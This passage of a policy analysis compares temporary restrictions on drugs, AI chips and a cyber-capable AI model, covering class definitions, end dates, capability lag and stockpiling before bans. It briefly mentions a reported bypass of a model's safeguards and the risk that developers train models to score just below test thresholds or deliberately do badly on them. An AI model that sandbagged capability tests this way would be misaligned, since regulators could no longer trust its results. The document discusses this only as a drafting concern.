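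The figures cannot show how much of the fall the class order caused. The individual orders had already made some of the most common versions illegal by February 2018, so they may have caused part of the fall. China, the main source, put its own controls on the whole class in May 2019. Traffickers were also moving to ordinary fentanyl made in Mexico, which was illegal throughout. There is no comparison group, and the number of encounters depends on what the police seize and which substances laboratories can recognise.

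Encounters also don't measure harm. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly ordinary fentanyl, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 36,000 in 2019, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most likely, the class order helped to end the trade in new variants while the trade in the original drug grew. A reviewer who looked only at the drugs the order covered would judge it a great success despite the rise in deaths.

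The class definition also burdened researchers. Anyone working with a Schedule I substance needs a specific DEA registration, which involves a research protocol, government review and secure storage. Researchers described delays and expense to GAO. This evidence comes largely from interviews, so it shows the kinds of burden but not how many studies were never started. When a class is untested, scientists need a Schedule I registration to find out whether a substance belongs in Schedule I. Federal scientists later tested some members of the class and found that a few had little or no opioid activity.

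### Temporary class drug orders in the United Kingdom

Britain created its own interim power in 2011 by adding section 2A to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. The Home Secretary can make a temporary class drug order if people are misusing a substance, or are likely to, and the misuse can have harmful effects. The minister must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an independent scientific body, or have received its recommendation. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most twelve months. Parliament must approve it within 40 sitting days.

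The order makes it a crime to supply, import or produce the substance, but not to possess a small amount for personal use. It therefore limits both the substance and the conduct it covers, so that users do not face prosecution for such possession while the council assesses the evidence.

In April 2015 the Home Secretary used the power against ethylphenidate, a stimulant chemically close to the medicine Ritalin. Shops were selling it openly as a "legal high", and people in Edinburgh were injecting it, often many times a day, which led to serious bacterial infections. The order also named four close chemical relatives, because the council expected sellers to switch to them. It did not cover methiopropamine, a stimulant from a different chemical family, related to methamphetamine. Users moved to that drug, and the council reported that its use had risen since the April order. The Home Secretary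 made a temporary order on methiopropamine in November 2015.

Yeung and colleagues (2017, *Addiction*) studied the order's effect on harm with an interrupted time-series analysis of infections among people who inject drugs in Lothian, the region around Edinburgh. This method projects the trend from before an intervention forwards and compares it with what happened afterwards. It gives better evidence than a simple before-and-after count because it allows for the existing trend. Infections had been climbing before the order and fell after it. The study covers only one region, where health services were responding to the outbreak in the same period, so the order probably explains some of the fall but not all of it. The study also doesn't show what the same order would have done in a place without a sudden outbreak tied to one product.

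The ethylphenidate case suggests that banning a named item can reduce harm even when a substitute arrives within months, if the substitute is less harmful or slower to spread. It also suggests that listing close relatives as well adds little burden. Both sets of drugs became permanently controlled in 2017, after ministers renewed the twelve-month orders.

By then Parliament had also tried a far broader boundary. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of almost anything that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, apart from listed exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Because the Act defines the class by effect, suppliers cannot escape it by redesigning a molecule while keeping the effect customers want. In 2018 a Home Office review found that open sale in shops had largely ended and that street dealers had taken over part of the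 trade. The effect proved difficult to define. Before the Act started, the government accepted the council's advice that poppers, a popular inhaled drug, fell outside it because they act on the brain only indirectly.

### Chips: from sale to rental

American controls on AI chips began with a capability boundary, set by an interim final rule of 7 October 2022 that covered advanced computing chips and computers containing them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It is twice the rate at which a chip can perform multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The current definition covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some with a TPP of 1,600 or more (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced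 Chips to China*, 2025). Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, has a TPP of 15,832.

The 2022 definition covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers a lawful substitute, the H800, which it had designed to compute as fast as the H100 but with slower links. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed.

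Chinese companies could still use the chips without buying them. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China or Macau, but it did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review (2026), demand fell in China and rose in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the most advanced chips. Some were probably smuggled onwards, but Chinese companies hardly needed smuggled chips if they could lawfully rent the same machines.

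BIS had supported that view in published advice, which WilmerHale quotes: "[t]he service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered some of these services. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for eighteen months.

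#### The data-centre control

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the regulations to control how data centres use the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

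A restriction based on who the user is works only as well as the seller knows the user, and most of the rule's requirements concern this. The exporter must be able to show how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. The rule also applies after delivery, so a data-centre company can need a licence for machines it has owned for years. Another article in National Law Review (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts providing the restricted access, whoever makes the change must get permission, and that exporters must warn recipients of this when they ship without a licence.

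The threshold covers data centres that are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if only a network connects them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that an operator therefore cannot get below the threshold by spreading one customer's work across its connected sites. But the threshold applies to the data centre, not the customer, so as the firms describe it, the rule does not add up what one Chinese company rents from unconnected providers. A regulator who wanted that total would need a much more burdensome rule that required reports from every provider.

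BIS does not convert the threshold into a number of chips, but the article in National Law Review does. It divides 12,000,000 by 15,832, the figure for one H100, and gets just under 758. It therefore takes 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, to cross the threshold. With newer chips it takes fewer, 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders had allowed more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

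Whether 757 chips is a small amount depends on the purpose. DeepSeek reported that its final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months on 2,048 H800s. The same run would take about five months on 757 chips of the same speed. V3 dates from 2024, and leading models now take far more computing power to train. So the threshold would greatly slow a company trying to match today's best models, but it would still allow ordinary cloud business, adapting existing models and slowly training fairly capable ones. The rule limits how much computing power a customer can have at any moment, but not the total over a year.

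Two other parts of the rule address ways of getting around the main one. The first requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The second makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own advanced chips made at foreign factories. A list of countries is a crude boundary, but applying it does not require identifying the final customer.

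Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Chinese companies may therefore turn to American hosts. That may be tolerable for security, since US authorities can investigate an American host much more easily than one in Malaysia, but only if they actually do so.

In January of the same year, BIS relaxed its control on direct sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Companies now face broadly the same kind of review whether they buy some advanced chips or rent a large number of them. This removes one reason to rent rather than buy, although the looser sales rules may affect China's total computing power more than the tighter rental rules.

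#### The exception for recommendation systems

The data-centre control sets a boundary by use when it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Holland & Knight quotes the definition, which requires a tool to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. WilmerHale adds that systems that generate new content do not qualify. The arrangement must also be reported to BIS.

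BIS exempts these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception considerably lowers the cost of the rule by letting large Chinese retailers and social media companies keep renting capacity for a major part of their business. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the same customers do both. The word "exclusively" is meant to deal with this, but BIS must rely on the data centre's account of what its customers run. The definition will also become outdated if shops start to use one generative model to choose products and write the text about them, because that model would fall outside the exception even though its purpose had not changed.

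The exception covers a commercial purpose but no scientific purpose. A company using computing power above the threshold would need a licence for medical research but not for choosing which advertisements to show. This is defensible because research is often harder than advertising to tell apart from military work, but it is an odd result for a rule about dangerous uses.

#### The claim about past conduct

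In the rule's preamble, BIS also reinterprets the older control on chips "for an entity" based in China, stating that it "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. BIS says the control also applies where the company bought them for use elsewhere or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre's capacity, meaning it used more than half. BIS advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves.

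This reading covers some data centres that fall below the new threshold. A data centre with 300 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 200, is far below 12,000,000 TPP but would meet the majority-use test. It could also have been in breach since 2023.

Law firms object to the assertions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls them significant but contestable, and National Law Review mocks them as retroactive. The Legal 500 briefing cites BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 to show that American export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access before this rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which is still before Congress, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access.

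BIS has a partial answer. The words "for an entity" date from 2023, after those opinions, and are broad enough to cover chips that someone installs abroad for one Chinese customer, whereas the opinions concerned cloud computing in general. The rule can also consistently call the data-centre control new, because that control also covers centres where Chinese customers use less than half of the capacity. But a company reading the 2023 text alongside BIS's published advice could reasonably have concluded that renting was allowed. If it was allowed, BIS is now describing lawful substitution as diversion. Such a dispute makes people less willing to rely on the limits of the next rule, because the agency may later claim that those limits were different.

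BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. The doubt about legal authority may therefore remain until a court resolves it or Congress passes the bill.

### Drawing the boundary around a model

AI models present the same choices, with some added difficulties. A restriction on a named model is easy to avoid, since a developer can adjust the model and release it under another name within weeks. An order can easily deal with this by covering the named model and anything derived from its weights, much as the ethylphenidate order named close relatives. In June, this would have settled whether an updated Fable 5 was a new product, but it would not have covered another developer's model with the same capabilities.

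The obvious way to define a class of models is by the computing power used to train them. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which the November rule removed, covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This measure is easy to state, and developers know a model's total before training ends. But it is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep getting more out of the same computing power and distillation can pass much of a large model's skill to a small one.

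A boundary based on tests would be closer to the actual worry. An order could cover any model that completes a set share of realistic cyberattack tasks, whoever made it. But officials would first have to agree on the tasks, run them on every candidate and decide how hard testers should try to get past a model's safeguards, which was the point in dispute in June. Developers would also know the tests and might train their models to score just below the threshold or to do badly on them. Publishing the capability and the legal threshold while keeping the exact tasks secret would reduce that risk, but it would make it somewhat harder for developers to check their own models.

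When a developer hosts a model, restricting only certain uses is practical from the first day, because the developer can block some kinds of request and let the rest through. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 did this before and after the order. Such filters don't help once a model's weights are public.

A drafter with a few days to act should usually start with a list of named models and their derivatives, and restrict only the uses that cause concern where a host can enforce that limit. Work on a capability definition should begin the same week, because the list will be out of date as soon as another developer's model matches those on it. Before signing, the drafter should also find out what a determined misuser could switch to immediately. If an unrestricted model is already capable enough for the misuse, adding names to the list will not help unless the order can cover that model too.

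## Setting how long the restriction lasts

The alternatives available to determined misusers also limit how long a restriction is worth keeping, so its end date should depend mainly on the capability lag. Within that limit, it should depend on how long defenders need to repair their systems. Regulators also need time to write a lasting rule, but in AI this usually takes longer than the lag.

### How far behind the alternatives are

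Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the leading models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The institute's range is more useful for drafting an order like June's because it concerns the skill that worried officials. It gives limited support to the RUSI analyst's view that the gap is wider for exploiting software flaws than on general benchmarks, since it covers only two models and its lower end equals Epoch AI's figure.

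Estimates of this kind are based on how long an open model took to match a leading model's capabilities, so a drafter who applies one to a new model assumes the next gap will be similar. The true lag could be longer, because an open model can match a leading model's score without having the same underlying skill, and because many people lack the hardware to run the largest models. It could also be shorter, particularly if rivals can distil the restricted model.

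The start date of the lag also matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April, two months before it released Fable 5. If Mythos Preview already had the skills that worried officials in June, competitors had been catching up for two months, and the June order could have gained at most two to five months instead of four to seven.

The relevant competitor is usually open-weight or foreign. The government can ask an American company to hold back an equally capable hosted model too, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but nobody can hold back weights that are already public.

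### What a given length gains

Under the first of the five tests, a restriction of length T protects for the shorter of T and the lag L. Any time beyond L adds burden but no protection. The table applies this test to the 18 days of the June order, the 30 days of Executive Order 14409 and a twelve-month ban, using lags of four months, seven months and, for contrast, two weeks.

| Length of restriction | Lag of two weeks | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
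|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 14 days of protection, then 4 days of cost alone | 18 days of protection | 18 days of protection |
| 30 days | 14 days of protection, then 16 days of cost alone | 30 days of protection | 30 days of protection |
| 12 months | 14 days of protection, then about 11½ months of cost alone | 4 months of protection, then 8 months of cost alone | 7 months of protection, then 5 months of cost alone |

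A twelve-month ban therefore burdens legitimate users for five to eight months after it has stopped delaying anyone willing to switch. It might still be better than no restriction if the early months are valuable enough. Let b be the value of delaying misusers by a month, c the monthly burden on everyone else, T the length of the restriction in months, and L the lag in months before misusers can switch. The net benefit is b times the shorter of T and L, minus c times T. With a lag of four months, a four-month restriction is worthwhile whenever b is greater than c, but a twelve-month one is worthwhile only if b is more than three times c. With a lag of seven months, b must be more than about 1.7 times c for the twelve-month ban to be worthwhile.

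In practice the drafter doesn't know L. Suppose it is equally likely to be four months or seven. The restriction is then certain to protect for the first four months, has a one-in-two chance of protecting in months five to seven, and does nothing after that. Restricting access in months five to seven is therefore worthwhile only if b is more than twice c. This is a reason to set the first term at the low end of the estimate and extend it only if a new measurement shows that the gap is still open.

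The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The restriction begins on the day the capability first appears. If it begins later, the drafter should subtract the difference from L.
- Nobody obtains the capability by theft or through an exemption.
- Misusers switch as soon as an alternative exists, and they have the machines and skill to use it. If they are slower, protection lasts longer than L.
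- The restriction doesn't change the lag. It might lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, or shorten it by sending customers and money to competitors.
- Each month of delay is worth the same, and each month of restriction costs the same. Both are simplifications, since delay loses value once defenders have finished their repairs, and costs may rise as users' projects stall or fall as they find other tools.

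The length of a restriction matters more when the lag is short. If the lag is four months, restrictions of 18 and 30 days are equally efficient, because both end well within it. If the lag is two weeks, the extra twelve days do harm without protecting anyone. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the lag for the flaws the Amazon researchers found was zero, and even a one-day order would have done harm without protecting anyone. A drafter who finds a lag near zero should skip the restriction and get the model to defenders quickly, since attackers already have something as good.

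An exception arises when the lag differs between users. A foreign intelligence service with its own data centre can switch to an open-weight model within days, while someone with little skill may depend on a polished hosted product and be unable to switch for months. Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence services, which probably have the shortest lag. The same evidence about models could justify a longer term for an order aimed at amateurs.

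### The time defenders and regulators need

To use a head start, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has long given vendors 90 days to produce a fix. If they meet that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. That makes about four months, which is as long as the entire lag Epoch AI estimates. Defenders can finish in time only if they have the restricted model from the first day, so their exemption matters as much as the end date.

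Some defenders will need more time for repairs than any plausible lag allows. HSF Kramer notes that Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, and old systems are often the hardest to repair. Extending the restriction past the lag doesn't help the owners of old systems, because attackers have another tool by then, so it is better to give these owners access first. On 2 June, Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). If defenders finish their repairs early, the restriction can end before the lag does.

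Regulators work on a much slower schedule. American drug law allows two years for a temporary order, and the Trump administration took eighteen months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. If an agency needs two years and the lag is four to seven months, keeping one model restricted until the lasting rule is ready imposes burdens for at least seventeen months without providing protection. The agency should write its lasting rule for the capability, which newer models will also have, and let the restriction on the old model end. It can then restrict a newer model if that one is dangerous and still ahead of the alternatives.

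When competitors need a long time to catch up, the time regulators need is a better guide to how long a restriction should last. A competitor may need years to copy an advanced chip or a jet engine, so a control that lasts while governments negotiate still delays them. US export law includes a temporary control based on that assumption, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used it on AI software.

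### The temporary classification 0Y521

BIS created the control in April 2012 for items that warrant restriction but aren't covered by the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology. The code is 0Y521, with the Y replaced by a letter from A to E for the type of item, such as D for software. BIS can add an item if the Defense and State departments agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. Exporters then need a licence to send the item to any country except Canada, and officials decide applications case by case. Companies cannot use BIS's appeals process to contest the classification.

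The classification lasts one year from the day BIS publishes it. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, provided the US government has proposed a matching control to an international body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. If BIS takes no further action, the item moves to a residual category called EAR99, which is subject to the export regulations but usually requires no licence. The control can last more than three years only if the under secretary who runs BIS determines that this serves national security or foreign policy and publishes the decision.

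The original 2011 proposal set an absolute maximum of three years, which some commenters thought was too long. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) replied in the final rule that a shorter period would leave too little time to negotiate with allies. It also concluded that three years might occasionally be too short, so it gave the under secretary the power to extend the restriction further. The bureau did, however, promise to try to send any proposal to allies within the first year.

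Officials can extend a control only if they have taken some action on a lasting rule, which stops them from renewing a control they have forgotten. But they don't have to check whether foreigners can already get the same thing elsewhere. BIS said it intended to follow the foreign availability provisions in the export law of the time, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring the check at each renewal.

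### The geospatial-imagery software

On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the classification for a kind of AI software. Its rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a system that learns to recognise patterns in images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data automatically. The software had to have a graphical interface in which a user could mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house. It also had to adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and then find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern. Software that lacked even one of these features was not covered.

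The rule took effect at once, and BIS invited comments afterwards. BIS said the government planned to propose the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The classification was due to end on 6 January 2021.

The government made its proposal in time, but the Wassenaar Arrangement didn't formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore extended the control to 6 January 2022, as its *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) explains. The pandemic also limited the members' discussions in 2021, and BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) gives this as the reason for a second extension, to 6 January 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reported that BIS would try again at that year's plenary meeting.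 It also said that industry had at first been confused by the control and opposed it, fearing that it would affect other AI products.

The plenary took place in December 2022. *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023), the rule with which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the plenary's decisions that October, lists fourteen revised entries, none of them for this software. The control therefore appears to have lapsed on 6 January 2023, with the software dropping to EAR99. This is an inference from the regulation. An extension by the under secretary would have required a published notice and a new date, but BIS's own copy of the table of 0Y521 items still gives 6 January 2023 for the software's release. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a commercial copy checked in June 2026, lists January 2022 as the last amendment.

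The software is still in the table, but that doesn't mean the control still applies. The same table includes an epoxy designed to hide components from X-ray imaging, with a release date of November 2016. BIS seems to leave expired entries in the table, so an exporter has to check the date to know whether a control still applies. An agency that uses end dates should remove entries when they expire.

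The control ended by default, as its designers intended, without anyone having to persuade an official to end it. But its three-year limit followed a diplomatic timetable, and the pandemic took up most of that time. The rules that extended the control contain no assessment of whether the software was still ahead of what foreign buyers could get. The published record also includes no reason for the control's end. Allies may have rejected the proposal, or officials may have lost interest in three-year-old software.

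Commerce could have considered the same classification for the weights of Fable 5 in June 2026. The classification would have required the agreement of the Defense and State departments, a public description and an end date, all of which the is-informed letter lacked. But it would have fitted poorly, because its first term of one year is five to eight months longer than the estimated lag, and a control on weights would not have reached people who only used the model over a network.

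### The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409

The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 is much shorter, at up to 30 days, and comes before trusted partners receive the model. It applies only to what the order calls a "covered frontier model" (quoted in Gorge News Center's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026), and whether a model qualifies depends on a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The developer plans the release date, and the order gives officials no power to hold the model back if they haven't finished the review by then.

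Mondaq describes the 30-day period as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. A draft that Trump had been due to sign on 21 May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump put off the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

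The length of the restriction matters to defenders as well as companies, because defenders' head start shrinks while only the government has the model. If the lag is four months, a 90-day review uses up three-quarters of that head start before any outside defender receives the model, a 30-day review uses up a quarter, and a 14-day review a little over a tenth. Defenders lose less if the government passes on the flaws it finds during the review, but it may want to keep some of them for its own use.

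The early cases are little help in judging whether 30 days is enough. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model shortly after the order, according to HSF Kramer. The order dates from 2 June and Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the preview lasted a week at most. It did not prevent the dispute over the bypass three days after release. A full month might have revealed the bypass, but some weaknesses appear only once many people look for them. For GPT-5.6, about twelve days passed between the limited release and the reported approval of a broad one, but the 30-day cap doesn't apply to that stage.

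The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. They finished it in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models officials have reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether any reached the 30-day limit.

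De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines. She points out that export rules have for decades included published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is sound for thresholds, though a test of cyber abilities is harder to publish safely than a key length. There is almost no security reason to keep deadlines secret, because knowing when a review must end doesn't help an attacker.

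### A date, a condition or both

A calendar date is easy to write, and no one has to judge when the restriction should end. But the drafter chooses the date at the start, when the evidence is weakest. It stays the same even if an open-weight model matches the restricted system in week three, or if defenders still need another week when the restriction expires.

A condition can follow the reason for the restriction more closely. An order could end when the developer fixes a named weakness, or when an unrestricted model reaches the same score on an agreed test. But whoever judges whether the condition is met may prefer to wait, and the drafter may choose a condition that nobody can meet. Anthropic concedes that making a model fully proof against bypasses is probably impossible, so an order that lasted until no bypass existed could be permanent. The condition should be a test result, such as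 the new classifier's success against the reported technique, and the order should name the tester and set a deadline for the test.

Combining a fixed date with a condition deals with most of these problems if the restriction ends at whichever comes first. If it ends at whichever comes later, the date becomes a minimum and an unmet condition can keep the restriction going indefinitely. The 0Y521 classification instead sets a fixed date and a condition that officials must meet before they can move it, which puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction to continue. For AI, the condition for extension should cover both the lag, with a new measurement of the best available alternative, and progress on a lasting rule.

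Based on the estimates from 2026, a restriction on a cyber-capable model could last four months, counted from the day the capability first appeared. It would end earlier if the developer passed the agreed test, if defenders finished their repairs, or if a testing body found an unrestricted model that was just as capable. Officials could extend it once, by three months, if the same body reported that no such model existed. Under the Atlantic Council's proposed thirty-day term, renewable on new evidence, officials would check the facts more often, which suits cases where they have only a suspicion. But covering the same seven months would take up to six renewals, and officials who must renew every month may start to do so without reviewing the evidence.

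## Handling what people already hold when the restriction starts

An end date does little good if people can stock up before the restriction begins. Starting the restriction immediately leaves no time to stockpile but interrupts lawful users' work. A grace period gives those users time to adapt, but it also lets the people the restriction targets buy as much as they can.

A stockpile delays the effect of a restriction. If a buyer holds S units and uses u a month, the restriction doesn't affect them for the first S/u months. A four-month restriction on a buyer with three months' supply therefore affects them for one month.

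A commenter had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for longer delays before new chip controls took effect. When BIS revised the controls in October 2023, it replied that a six-month delay to the October 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It allowed 30 days for most of the new rule. Even that was apparently too long for Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, because within a week of the announcement the government told the company that the licence requirement applied to them immediately.

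### Three windows in the chip controls

On 16 May 2019 BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Four days later it issued a temporary general licence, which let any company continue certain dealings with Huawei without applying for an individual licence. This "grants operators time to make other arrangements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019). The licence was meant for supporting existing customers and updating the software on existing hardware, according to International Trade Insights (2019). Huawei's suppliers still needed an individual licence for everything else, and BIS's default was to refuse it.

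The licence was to last 90 days. In August 2019, BIS extended it by another 90 and, on the same day, added 46 more affiliates to the list (Willkie, *Department of Commerce extends temporary general license*, 2019). In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) justified a further 90 days on the grounds that carriers in remote parts of the US depended on Huawei equipment. Two shorter extensions followed, and then a last one, published in the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020), which ran to 13 August 2020 and brought the total to almost fifteen months. Rural carriers probably needed money more than time. In December 2020, four months after the licence expired, Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace their equipment.

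Nobody appears to have published a count of what Huawei bought under the licence. The best figure for its stockpile is the inventory total in its audited accounts, which was about 167 billion yuan (roughly $24 billion) at the end of 2019, 73% more than a year earlier. The total is reliable, but it includes finished products and goods from every country, and some of the buying came before the listing. Much of the later buying was probably lawful without the licence, because the American controls did not cover many foreign-made goods with little American content. The licence was too narrow to explain much of the increase.

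The second window opened on 15 May 2020, the day BIS announced the licence's last extension. A new rule required a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Factories that had started producing such chips by that day had 120 days, until 14 September, to ship them. Huawei could not use the window to place new orders. The main manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, said in July that it had accepted none since 15 May.

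TSMC's annual reports give the best estimate of what Huawei obtained. They do not name customers, but analysts generally take Huawei to be the second-largest, which accounted for 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 12% in 2020. Total revenue grew by about a quarter, so Huawei seems to have spent slightly more in the eight and a half months before the cut-off than in all of 2019. The percentages are reliable apart from rounding, but they do not show how much Huawei bought during the 120 days and how much in the months before, when it expected tighter controls and may have placed large orders.

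The third window was the shortest and seems to have let through the most. On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration announced controls that, among other measures, restricted the sale to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply in full. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarizes the controls.

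Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the Korean manufacturer Samsung sent China seven million HBM stacks in those few weeks of notice, out of 13 million that China obtained from all suppliers. They estimate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips, or about eight per chip. At that rate, Samsung's seven million would supply roughly 875,000 chips. That is more than a year of production for Huawei, which they expected to make 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. They expected China's own leading memory company to make only about two million stacks in 2026.

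The seven million figure is much less certain than TSMC's accounts. It comes from a single industry analysis firm, SemiAnalysis, which also describes Samsung as exporting all it could that quarter, so some of the stacks may have left before 2 December. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives the same number and values the stacks at over $1 billion, but it may be repeating SemiAnalysis. TrendForce relays a separate account from CSIS, whose sources said Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a year. That roughly agrees with the estimate, but it is also second-hand. The evidence supports a large rush, but its exact size is uncertain.

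The rush also began long before the announcement. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* cited a source who said that Chinese companies had been buying since early 2024, and that China made up about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year. Patel and colleagues blame officials and the press for signalling the controls months ahead. They say the window is longer for chip-making equipment, because Japan and the Netherlands adopt matching controls about six months after the US, if at all, and that Chinese companies order years' worth of machines in the meantime.

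SemiAnalysis also reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that the chips are built from, from TSMC in breach of the controls. Huawei did not get these dies under the 2020 window, so a shorter window would not have stopped them, though they are sometimes counted as part of the stockpiles.

### The US assault weapons ban

For ten years from 13 September 1994, Congress banned semiautomatic assault weapons and most ammunition magazines that held more than ten rounds. The ban covered 18 named models and other semiautomatic guns with two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock or a flash hider. It exempted everything made before the ban began, which people could still own, sell and buy.

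*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department, estimated that people already owned more than 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines when the ban began. The stock had grown while Congress debated the ban. Distributors raised their prices for assault weapons by as much as 50%, and manufacturers made more than twice their usual number in 1994. The extra supply brought prices back down by about 1996.

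The evaluation examined whether the ban had made the weapons and magazines scarcer, whether criminals had then used them less, and whether gunfire had killed or injured fewer people. To measure scarcity, Koper and colleagues tracked prices, production and imports. To measure criminal use, they compared the share of banned weapons and magazines among the guns police recovered before and after the ban. Using shares instead of counts allowed for the general fall in gun crime during the 1990s. The study had no matched group of cities without a ban, and it relied on places with usable records, so it is better evidence that criminals' use changed than that the ban caused the change.

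Assault weapons' share of gun crimes fell by 17% to 72% across six cities, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. Use of assault rifles did not clearly fall, partly because manufacturers sold legal versions without the listed features. But most studies found that assault weapons had accounted for only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban. Guns with large magazines had accounted for 14% to 26%, and their use did not consistently fall.

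| Guns that police recovered | Share with large magazines before the ban | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all guns | 13.5% (1993) | 10.3% (2002–03) |
| Baltimore, violent crimes only | 14.0% (1993) | 13.7% (2002–03) |
| Milwaukee, murder investigations | 20.9% (1991–93) | 32.4% (1995–98) |
| Anchorage, handguns in serious crimes | 26.2% (1992–93) | 22.4% (1995–2002) |

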